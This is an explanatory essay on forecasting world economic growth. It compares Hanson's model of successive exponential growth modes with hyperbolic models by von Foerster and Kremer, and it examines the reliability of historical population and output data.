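# Forecasting economic growth from past growth modes: whether the present mode slows and a faster one follows

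## How growth over thousands of years is measured and described

The world economy has grown at very different speeds in different ages. Under foraging, output probably took around 200,000 years to double. Under farming it took about a thousand years, and since the industrial revolution it has taken a few decades. Economists have used this record to forecast growth, but they interpret it differently. Some see a few long periods of roughly steady growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate. Others think growth has accelerated all along because a larger economy grows faster.

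Both readings concern world product, also called gross world product, which is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is gross domestic product (GDP) for the whole planet. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) gives estimates of it going back to AD 1.

### Growth rates and the three kinds of growth

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at that rate. For a constant rate g, written as a decimal, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or roughly 70 divided by the percentage when the percentage is small.

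| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Output after 100 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 867 years | 1.08 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 19 |
| 11% | 6.6 years | 34,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 250 billion |

The top row is close to the growth rate that the economist Robin Hanson fits to the farming era. The second is near the rate of recent decades. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is a little under 4% a year. The rates of 11% and 30% come from forecasts. No interval averages more than 6% a year in the tables of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, by the economic historian De Long (1998).

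Exponential growth here means growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. In everyday speech, "exponential" often means "faster and faster" instead. An economy whose output doubles every fifty years, from 100 to 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, grows exponentially at about 1.4% a year.

Growth is superexponential when the percentage growth rate rises over time. For example, if an economy's output at fifty-year intervals is 100, 110, 132, 172 and 240, it grows by 10% in the first half-century, then by 20%, 30% and 40%. If this pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating, but output remains finite at every future date.

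Hyperbolic growth is a special kind of superexponential growth in which the rate rises with a power of the level of output. In the simplest version the rate is proportional to the level, so each doubling of output halves the time to the next one. Output might start at 100 in year 0 and reach 200 in year 100, 400 in year 150, 800 in year 175 and 1,600 halfway through year 187. The doublings take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and however many more one adds, the total never passes 200 years. The formula therefore reaches infinity in year 200, its explosion date. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the date is a sign that the formula must fail by then and not a literal forecast. (The power in question is the scale exponent B, which is 1 in this example and 0 for exponential growth.)

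A growth mode is a long period in which one way of producing and innovating sets a characteristic growth rate for the whole economy. Foraging, farming and industry are the usual candidates. Hanson (1998) argues in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that many activities inside an economy grow faster than the whole for a while, but almost all slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, he writes, one keeps its pace and reshapes the economy around itself until total growth rises to match.

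A series of such modes, each faster than the last, produces superexponential growth over the full period. The two camps therefore agree that growth has sped up, but disagree about whether the growth rate rose continuously or in a few steps, staying constant between them. Settling this requires good data from within the supposedly constant periods.

### Output before there were accounts

No national accounts exist for early dates, so researchers estimate world product by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per head, which they set close to subsistence. For 10,000 BC, Roodman's post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion.

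Thomas Malthus provided the justification for treating income per head as nearly fixed. Under Malthusian conditions, population grows when income per head is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Land is limited, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the last. A better plough raises incomes at first, but more children then survive, and the population grows until income per head falls back to its old level.

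Kremer (1993) models the link between population and output in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, α is a number below 1, and land is fixed. Income per head is then A·p^(α−1). If population adjusts until income per head equals subsistence, ȳ, it settles at p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). The term 1−α is the share of output that goes to land, and Kremer regards one third as a generous estimate of it. With that value, a doubling of technology raises population eightfold. Output also rises eightfold, because income per head has not changed. Since population and output grow at the same rate, output can be estimated by multiplying population by the constant ȳ.

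History seems to have followed this pattern for a long time. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, summarises evidence that the average standard of living rose very little for thousands of years, while technology improved and population grew a great deal. Hanson (2000), a later version of the growth-modes paper, accepts population as a reasonable guide to world product until about 1500, when output per head began to rise.

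De Long's estimates illustrate both the long Malthusian period and its end. The growth rates in the last column follow from his totals.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per head (1990 dollars) | World product (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 344 | 1.4 | – |
| AD 1 | 170 | 404 | 69 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | 494 | 131 | 0.06% |
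| 1500 | 425 | 512 | 218 | 0.10% |
| 1800 | 900 | 722 | 650 | 0.4% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,263 | 2,052 | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 6,103 | 38,282 | 3.0% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1500, population rose about a hundredfold and income per person rose by half. Between 1800 and 2000, population rose sevenfold and income per person more than eightfold, so measuring growth by population alone would miss most of it.

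The demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanies rising income, broke the link between rising output and faster population growth. De Long finds that from the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War, population growth rose with income, as Malthus would have expected. After the war, birth rates fell across large parts of the world even as incomes rose. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, has since halved.

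### Where the numbers come from

Nearly every long series derives from the same few publications. For the time before 10,000 BC, the usual source is a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey in *Scientific American*. Deevey multiplied the area he thought humans occupied by a plausible density. For 300,000 BC, as Roodman reconstructs it, he multiplied 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre to get about a million people. Deevey later called the treatment "not very professional". Birchenall (2007), in the preliminary paper *Population and Technology*, objects that Deevey assumed both the area and the density rose throughout, so the accelerating growth in his series follows from his assumptions.

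Newer population estimates are not obviously better than older ones. Hanson called Deevey's numbers "forty year old speculations" and replaced them partly with a 1984 estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman checked that estimate and found that the area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million people.

For population figures from 10,000 BC onwards, most authors rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, by the economic historian Guinnane (2021), examines how they arrived at their figures. In some cases they worked backwards from the first census. In others they estimated how many people a region's type of economy could probably feed, or gave places they thought similar the same growth rate. For 35% of countries the growth between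 the years 1 and 1000 is identical, and Austria gains exactly 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged much of this. They wrote that there are almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, but still printed a figure for it. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023) reports that they based their estimates for the period before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

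McEvedy and Jones preferred their world population total for AD 1 partly because it better fit the exponential curve that they thought everyone agreed on. A researcher who uses their estimates to test whether population grew exponentially is therefore partly testing their expectations.

Angus Maddison, whose work dominates estimates of historical income, used the atlas extensively for the years before 1500. Guinnane counts revisions to only 23% of its figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. The standard modern series, Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, also depends on the atlas because it uses growth rates from Maddison's own database for the years before 1820. For later years, it uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project.

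De Long took his populations from Kremer, who had taken them from McEvedy and Jones and, for the earliest dates, from Deevey. To estimate income before 1820, De Long relied on the Malthusian idea that population grows faster when income is higher, and inferred income from population growth. In the data from 1820 to the Second World War, one extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per head, and he applied that ratio to earlier periods. Roodman doubts that a relation observed while the world was leaving Malthusian conditions also holds under those conditions. Maddison's later figures add to the doubt, since they show income per head falling from $467 in AD 1 to $453 in 1000, while De Long's estimates rise from $404 to $494. That rise accounts for nearly a third of the economic growth De Long finds over those thousand years.

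The table above uses De Long's series without his correction for new goods. He prefers the corrected version, which multiplies growth since 1800 by a further factor of four, reasoning that about three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. He admits the size of the factor is somewhat arbitrary. Roodman omits the correction because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and nobody can say by how much.

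### How much the figures can bear

The long series rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because their compilers copied from each other. De Long remarked that the closeness of the population estimates does not show that they are correct, "just that they are the same". Estimates by specialists working independently differ far more. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a blog post by an ancient historian, reports that serious population estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman empire under Augustus and by a factor of twenty for the Americas in 1492. HYDE, a historical database that rests largely on McEvedy and Jones, gives the error in world population as ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

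The sourcing is worst for the period that matters most for the farming era. Kremer says his figures for years before 200 BC rest on "archaeological and anthropological evidence". Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced them and concluded that, as far as he could tell, all the figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades before Kremer wrote.

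Kremer anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide a link between size and growth, and that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps with exponential curves, this would also count against his hyperbolic model. Both points are fair, but they do not answer Birchenall's objection to Deevey's figures, which implies a bias in favor of the model. Nor do they help with a series in which one mistaken total can reverse the trend.

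The researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a reply to Garfinkel that the total for AD 1 is such a case. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then to 1500, so growth accelerated within the farming era. But if the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, 255 million instead of 170 million, which is well within HYDE's margin, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed.

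Average growth rates over very long spans are much more reliable. If the population of 10,000 BC was ten times larger or smaller than the 4 million in the tables, average growth up to AD 1 would still be between about 0.01% and 0.06% a year. No plausible error brings that near the 3% at which world product grew in the twentieth century, so the large difference between farming and industrial growth is well established. Knowing how the growth rate changed within the farming era would help show whether growth sped up in steps or gradually, but estimates of those changes are mostly guesswork before about 1500. Archaeologists have begun to supply independent evidence from radiocarbon dates, which has its own difficulties.

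These figures are so imprecise that very different descriptions fit them. Kremer found population growth roughly proportional to population over most of the past million years. Birchenall reports that three constant rates also fit the data remarkably well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since. In Kremer's description, growth speeds up as the economy expands. In Birchenall's, growth is steady for long periods and changes abruptly twice, with no indication of when a third change might come. The usual economic forecast, as Roodman summarises it, is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up.

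## Hanson's model of 2000: history as a few exponential modes

Birchenall's three constant rates describe growth within each age but not the change from one age to the next. Hanson's paper models these changes by joining a few exponential curves with a formula that allows each change to be abrupt or slow. It then uses the fitted curves to estimate when another mode might arrive and how fast the economy would then grow. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the Cold Takes site, calls this the main attempt its author knows of to explore whether an even faster mode might follow the industrial one.

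The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper contains both fits, the sample dates and the back-test discussed here. He revised the paper in October and December of that year, and the wording of the forecast changed.

Hanson fitted his model to 54 data points. Those from 10,000 BC onwards come from De Long's preferred series, which includes an allowance for new goods. For earlier dates Hanson had only two points, a population of about ten thousand in 2 million BC, based on genetic evidence, and one of half a million, which he placed at 750,000 BC. His growth rate for foraging therefore rests on little more than three population guesses.

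### Adding exponentials together

In the simplest version, world product is the sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate forever. If the parts have starting sizes A₁, A₂ and so on, and doubling times D₁, D₂ and so on, output at time t is

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

The fastest-growing sector starts out tiny and eventually dominates the economy. Suppose farming doubles every 909 years, a new sector doubles every 15 years, and the new sector makes up 1% of output. Total growth is then 0.12% a year instead of 0.08%, a difference far too small to find in the historical record. A century later, the new sector is half the economy and total growth is above 2% a year.

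Hanson needed four such terms. The May 2000 text gives these values:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
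| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

The fourth column gives the number of times the doubling time halved from one mode to the next. It halved 8.1 times from hunting to farming, so the farming economy grew about 270 times faster. The last column compares output at the end of a mode with what the earlier modes would have produced by then on their own.

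The row for animal brains is not part of the fit. Fossils suggest that the mass of the largest animal doubled roughly every 70 million years and that brain volume, relative to body size, doubled every 50 million. Hanson combined the two into a doubling time of 34 million years for the largest brain. He included the row because he thought an economy like ours could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. His forecasts use the row, although he concedes that brain size does not translate very directly into world product.

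Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four-term sum, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Most of the four-term sum's error comes from swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years that no term describes. A three-term sum fits visibly worse.

Hanson could find no natural interpretation for the unnamed mode with a doubling time of 58 years. It apparently smooths the transition from farming to industry; without it, the sum of the farming and industry modes would switch too quickly from one to the other.

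### The CES combination

Hanson's remedy was to replace the plus sign with a formula whose sharpness he could adjust. Economists call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination. If x is the old mode's term and y is the new mode's, output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a decides how sharp the transition is, and the growth rate shows how. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

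growth of C = w·(growth of y) + (1 − w)·(growth of x), where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The economy's growth rate is therefore a weighted average of the two modes' rates. The weight w on the new mode is one half when the two terms are equal, whatever the value of a. When they differ, a larger a gives more weight to the larger term. If the new term is one tenth the size of the old one, its weight is 9% with a = 1, the plain sum. With a = 2.4 its weight is only 0.4%, so growth barely changes until the new term has nearly caught up, and then changes fast. With a = 0.094 its weight is already 45%, and the growth rate rises slowly over a very long time.

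As a becomes very large, C approaches whichever term is larger, and the switch is instantaneous. As a approaches 0, the weights stay at one half and the transition takes forever. (Hanson describes this limit as the product of the two terms, with their growth rates added together. The formula as he wrote it gives the average of the rates.)

He nested the formula to combine three modes, and the May 2000 text gives this fit:

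| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings of world product | Power a of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

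A very gradual industrial transition replaces the mysterious fourth mode. On these numbers, the weight of industry passes one tenth around 1806 and nine tenths only around 2234, about 67 doublings of the industrial term later. The same stage of the farming transition took fewer than three doublings of the farming term.

Hanson interprets the powers as describing how the modes interact. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one displaced the other. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming released workers for industry and farms adopted industrial methods. The formula makes the whole economy only a third larger than either term when the hunting and farming terms are equal, but about 1,600 times larger when the farming and industry terms are equal. Nearly all modern output comes from the combination, so x and y are no longer the sizes of two sectors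 that a statistician could measure.

"Industry" is also a loose label. The CES fit puts the crossover in 2020, which, as Hanson notes, makes sense only if much of the non-farming economy still belongs to the old mode.

The CES version fits modestly better than the four-term sum, with the same number of free parameters. Its average error is 1.7% instead of 1.8%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. In the sum, industry is an almost completed mode that doubles output every 15 years, whereas in the CES version, the 15-year doubling time of the late twentieth century is a halfway stage in a transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years. Such a small difference in fit cannot settle the underlying growth rate of industry, and Hanson's headline forecast depends on that rate.

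### Why a faster mode could go unused

Taken literally, Hanson's equations give a strange reason for the long period of growth at a farming pace: industry was already growing, but was still too small to notice. Roodman points out that the equations place the seeds of every later revolution among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, each growing at its own rate. In the four-term sum, the industrial term is smaller than one person's subsistence income before the early fifteenth century, so it cannot describe anything real in that period.

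Hanson's own explanation is that a new way of growing might be impossible in an economy below a certain size, density or level of technology. His essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, suggests that farming may not have been feasible until hunters lived densely enough, or industry until there were enough farmers. On this account, a graph of growth rate against world product looks like a staircase. The growth rate stays constant as output expands, then steps up when output reaches the size that the next mode requires.

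A variation replaces the fixed threshold with a yearly chance of discovering a new mode, proportional to the size of the economy. Hanson remarks that this too predicts a transition at roughly a predetermined scale. This is because output grows exponentially, so most of the chance of discovery comes in the last few doublings. If the yearly chance is c times output Y, and output grows at a steady rate g, the probability that nobody has yet made the discovery is about e^(−cY/g). The output by which discovery is 90% likely is therefore only 22 times the output by which it is 10% likely, whatever the values of c and g. That is about four and a half doublings, compared with about 25 in history so far.

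In the same calculation, the output at which discovery becomes likely is proportional to g, because a fast-growing economy passes through each size quickly and has less time there to make the discovery. This implies, though Hanson does not say so, that if c stays the same, a mode that grows 250 times faster than the last should end at an output about 250 times larger. Farming roughly fits this pattern. It grew about 250 times faster than hunting and raised output by 7.6 doublings, a factor of nearly 200. This is a single comparison and could be a coincidence. But if the rule held in general, the growth rate would rise in steps, roughly in proportion to output, and over long periods the mode model would look much like its rival.

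Neither explanation identifies what crosses the threshold. Many famous inventions evidently did not cross it. Hanson's essay places fire, writing, cities, printing, steam engines and electricity within modes, because none of them separately raised the growth rate of the whole economy. Another of his essays had argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, so no single technology was likely to push it quickly into very fast growth. When Finney reposted the first essay, he asked how this argument fitted with a forecast in which some computer technology causes such a jump.

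### Science as industry's fast sector

If a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside a slow economy, it should leave traces before the transition. For farming, Hanson points to peoples living on domesticated plants and animals, whose numbers seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming became dominant. For industry, he looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years while the rest of the economy grew much more slowly.

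Hanson's candidate for what was new in the industrial mode is science. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. Between 1650 and 1750, journals and scientific societies had both doubled roughly every 30 years. Hanson suggests that the new element may have been the way knowledge spread. Seeds and tools had passed between neighbours with little specialisation, whereas scientific knowledge passed between articulate specialists in the same subject, wherever they lived.

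The match in timing is interesting, but the growth rates match only loosely. Price's measures varied widely, with the number of "important" discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. With so many measures, one was likely to have a doubling time near the 15 years of the four-term sum. None had one as short as the 6.3 years of the CES fit, so Hanson has to suppose that some very broad measure of science-like activity would. He says the coincidence supports the idea "only weakly".

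### From the fits to a forecast

To forecast the next mode, Hanson had to assume that it would resemble the earlier ones in some respect. He treated the size of each speed-up and the amount of growth each mode produced as draws from distributions that do not change over time, so past values indicate what the next ones might be.

Industry's doubling time in the CES fit is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. In the three past speed-ups, the doubling time halved 7.2, 7.3 and 7.9 times.

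- 329 weeks divided by 2^7.2, which is 147, gives 2.2 weeks.
- 329 weeks divided by 2^7.9, which is 239, gives 1.4 weeks.

Hanson, presumably working with unrounded parameters, gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The four-term sum gives a much wider range, with samples of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The two longest come from the unnamed mode and its successor.

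The date is harder, because it is not obvious what should repeat. Hanson tried several assumptions:

| Assumption | Sample dates from earlier economic modes | Sample date from animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum: industry raises world product by as many doublings as an earlier mode | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES fit: the same assumption | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES fit: industry's own term doubles as often, while dominant, as an earlier mode's did | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

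Three of these dates had already passed when he published them. In the CES fit, output had doubled more than nine times under industry by 2000, more than under either farming or hunting, even though by another definition the industrial mode had not fully arrived. The last row avoids this problem by counting doublings from the crossover. Its dates are essentially 2020 plus 7.6 or 8.9 doublings of 6.3 years each, so they are only as reliable as those two parameters.

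Hanson's later essay puts the next transition within about seven more doublings, or seventy years. Industry has gone through nine doublings so far, and seven more would bring it to sixteen, the number for animal brains. The outer limit of the forecast therefore seems to come from the only mode that isn't economic, which is based on the fossil record of animals.

Hanson's forecast also changed between versions of the paper. In June 1998, Hanson (1998) forecast in *Long-Run Growth Trends* a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within the next 50 years or so. That is close to the range from the four-term sum. By May 2000, using the CES formula, he found it hard to escape the conclusion that the world would probably see a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he gave the doubling time in days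 instead of weeks, but wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" it. He had narrowed the forecast from a range of years to a range of days by changing how he joined the curves, with no new evidence about any transition.

### The test on data up to 1900

To check his method, Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast the growth of world product from 1900 to 2000. The four-term sum gave a factor of 35, and the CES version a factor of 22. The actual factor in De Long's series was 37.

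Both results compare well with a plain extrapolation. If output had kept growing at its average rate for 1875 to 1900, it would have risen only 14-fold. The fits captured the acceleration in growth and projected it forward.

There are two reasons to discount this success, though. Hanson chose the formula and the number of terms after seeing the twentieth century, so the forecast tested only the parameters. The factor of 37 also includes a doubling that comes purely from De Long's allowance for new goods. Without it, world product rose 18.7-fold. The allowance adds a constant 0.7 percentage points a year from 1800 onwards, so a fit to the data up to 1900 already included it, which made that part of the next century's growth easy to predict.

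The version Hanson preferred did worse. He attributes this to timing, because the data up to 1900 put the CES crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. The estimated doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, and he concludes that his estimates of growth rates are more reliable than his estimates of dates.

That stability supports the 6.3-year estimate, but the CES model gives a mathematical reason for caution. Its growth rate follows an S-shaped curve that starts at farming's rate and levels off at industry's. While the new mode's weight is small, the curve is nearly exponential, and many different ceilings fit it about equally well. The ceiling can be estimated only from how the curve begins to bend. On the full dataset the midpoint falls in 2020, so all of Hanson's data lie in the lower half of the curve. A 6.3-year doubling time means world growth of 11% a year,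 a rate that appears nowhere in his data, and he gives no margin of error for it.

### The years since 2000

The crossover date has now passed, which allows a test that Hanson could not make. At the crossover the two modes have equal weight, so the growth rate is the simple average of theirs. A doubling time of 909 years corresponds to ln 2 / 909, or 0.08% a year, and one of 6.3 years to ln 2 / 6.3, or 11.0%. The average is 5.5% a year. (These rates compound continuously; as an ordinary annual rate, 5.5% becomes 5.7%.)

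Actual growth has been much lower. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out at 3.6% a year. The International Monetary Fund puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because Hanson fitted it to a series that includes De Long's allowance for new goods and so grows faster than official statistics, which have no similar allowance. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses De Long's figures without the allowance. The last column of the next table extends the allowance past 2000 at the same 0.7 points a year, an assumption that favors Hanson's model. All rates compound continuously, and those before 2000 follow from De Long's totals.

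| Period | CES fit | Measured growth | Measured growth plus the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.1% |

The allowance closes less than half of the gap. The bigger problem is that the CES fit gets the direction of change wrong. It has growth rising for another two centuries as industry's weight increases, but in the data growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell. The series Hanson used already showed the fall, but a curve fitted to the level of output over two million years could smooth over it.

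The shortfall in the level of output is still small by historical standards. Even with the allowance, output in 2019 was about 16% below where the CES curve would have taken it from its actual level in 2000. De Long's series has world product falling by 19% between 1100 and 1300, and nobody takes that as the end of the farming mode. A defender of the fit could treat the past half-century as another swing of the same kind. For that defence to work, growth would have to rise and stay higher within the industrial mode, before any successor began.

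The more natural conclusion is that the 6.3-year doubling time and the 2020 crossover are wrong. The four-term sum fits the data better. It implies growth of about 4.5% a year for the whole period since 2000, close to the 4.3% measured up to 2019 with the allowance included, though somewhat above the most recent figures. The record since 2000 is therefore much stronger evidence against Hanson's preferred way of joining the modes than against the existence of modes. It fits reasonably well with an industrial mode that reached full speed some time in the twentieth century.

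At 4.3% growth, industry's corrected doubling time is 16 years, which makes it 57 times faster than farming instead of 144 times. If the next mode speeds up by a factor between this 57 and the 246 that separates farming from hunting, its doubling time will be about three to fifteen weeks. That is several times slower than Hanson's one to two weeks, but still far faster than any growth so far. Hanson has sometimes mixed the two versions. *Flexible Law Wins*, a later blog post of his, gives the current doubling time as about fifteen years but also says that doubling times fell by a factor of over 150 in each past transition, which for industry requires the six-year figure.

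The predicted dates are much less robust. Counting from 1903 in the four-term fit, with a doubling every 15 years, industry's own term matches farming's number of doublings in about 2016 and hunting's in about 2034. The same rule gave 2067 and 2075 with the CES parameters. *Flexible Law Wins* describes the next transition as "already overdue" judging by the number of doublings, but still expects it only within a century or so. With so few past modes to compare, a missed date is weak evidence about whether a transition is coming, but it does suggest that modes do not reliably end after a fixed amount of growth.

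The central claim remains untested. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* restates it as a prediction that, within a century or so, a change lasting about five years will leave the economy doubling every month or faster. A commenter objected that this is not much of a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, most people who had heard it would be dead. There would also be no early warning, since a transition as gradual as the industrial one, but ending in a doubling time of two weeks, would be over within a few years. Under Hanson's model, one would therefore expect growth of 3 or 4% a year right up to the change, just as one would if no change were coming.

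## The rival model: growth that accelerates continuously

The continuous model has no modes, and so no transitions to wait for. It covers foraging, farming and industry with a single equation in which a larger economy grows faster. If y is the size of the economy, or of the population in the earliest versions, then

growth rate of y = s·y^B

The constant s sets the overall pace, and B is the scale exponent. Doubling output doubles the growth rate if B is 1, but raises it by only 46% if B is 0.55, roughly Roodman's estimate. A negative B would describe growth that slows as size increases, as in an animal population running short of food.

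### Where the explosion date comes from

The growth rate is the yearly change in y divided by y, so dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Moving the y terms to one side and integrating from a starting value y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The left side is 1/y^B, which gets smaller as the economy gets larger. It falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. A straight line that keeps falling must reach zero, and this one does so at

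t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

When 1/y^B is zero, y is infinite, so t_c is the explosion date. Rewriting the solution in terms of it gives

y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

Any positive B, however small, leads to such a date. Substituting the solution back into the first equation shows that the growth rate equals 1/(B·(t_c − t)), so the time left is 1/(B × growth rate). An economy growing at 1% a year has 100 years left if B is 1 and 200 years if B is 0.5. Each doubling of the economy takes a fixed share of the remaining time, half when B is 1 and about a third when B is 0.55.

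This history forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales for both output and the years remaining until the explosion date. The graph can make the model seem to fit better than it does, because whoever draws it must first choose that date, which determines how far apart the most recent points lie.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) were the first to fit this equation to the human population, in *Doomsday*. They reasoned from game theory. In most species, growth slows as numbers rise because individuals compete for food. Humans, however, can communicate and therefore form coalitions. If the coalitions become large enough, the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature, and each additional person makes that player stronger.

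They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. Their best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the calendar year. The exponent is 1/B in the notation used here, so B was 1.01. The typical error was about 7%. The explosion date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in the middle of November. The authors chose Friday the 13th, which Open Philanthropy's post takes as a sign that they were joking. It was also von Foerster's birthday, according to *Understanding Understanding* (2003), a collection of his essays. Two weeks later came Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

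The paper's serious purpose was to argue for population control. It predicted that technology would continue to feed everyone, so people would be squeezed to death instead of starving. It proposed a "peoplo-stat" to keep the population constant, which at the time meant halving the birth rate. To show how long the trend had lasted, it pointed out that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

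The next table compares their formula with the population figures that Kremer later compiled. The figure for 2000 comes from De Long.

| Year | Population (millions) | 1960 formula (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 16 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 28 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 64 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 95 |
| 1000 | 265 | 187 |
| 1500 | 425 | 362 |
| 1800 | 900 | 833 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,481 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2,792 |
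| 1990 | 5,333 | 5,034 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 6,884 |

The fit is good from 1500 to 1990, including three decades after the paper appeared. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, population was still above the formula's prediction. But its growth rate had already fallen below the formula's, at 1.8% a year in the 1980s instead of the required 2.4%. Population stayed above the prediction only because it had started the decade well above it.

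As of early October 2026, the date is about five weeks away. The formula gave about 200 billion people for the start of the year, but there are a little over eight billion. Von Foerster and colleagues had felt safe because, measured in years, they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, but that extrapolation covered infinitely many doublings of the population.

The early rows show a different problem, with population growing much faster between about 5000 BC and AD 1 than the hyperbola allows. The formula is more than five times too high at the start of that period and little more than half of Kremer's figure at the end. If the ancient figures are even roughly right, the spread of farming was a large departure from the curve.

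### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The coalition argument left it unclear what larger numbers actually contribute. Kremer supplied a mechanism with three links.

The first runs from people to ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions. An invention also costs the same however many people use it, because one farmer's use of a better way to plant does not stop another from using it. Economists call such a good nonrival. Kremer therefore makes the growth rate of technology A proportional to population p:

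growth rate of A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Better technology then raises output from the same land and labour, which is the second link. The third is the Malthusian one, which makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, where 1−α is land's share of output. Putting the links together gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1−α)]·p

which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. If land's share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Those people then make technology improve about 3% faster than before.

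The loop applies to any group of societies that share ideas, however slowly, and in recent centuries that group has been the whole world. A populous country therefore need not grow faster than a small one. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but used technologies invented by at least as many.

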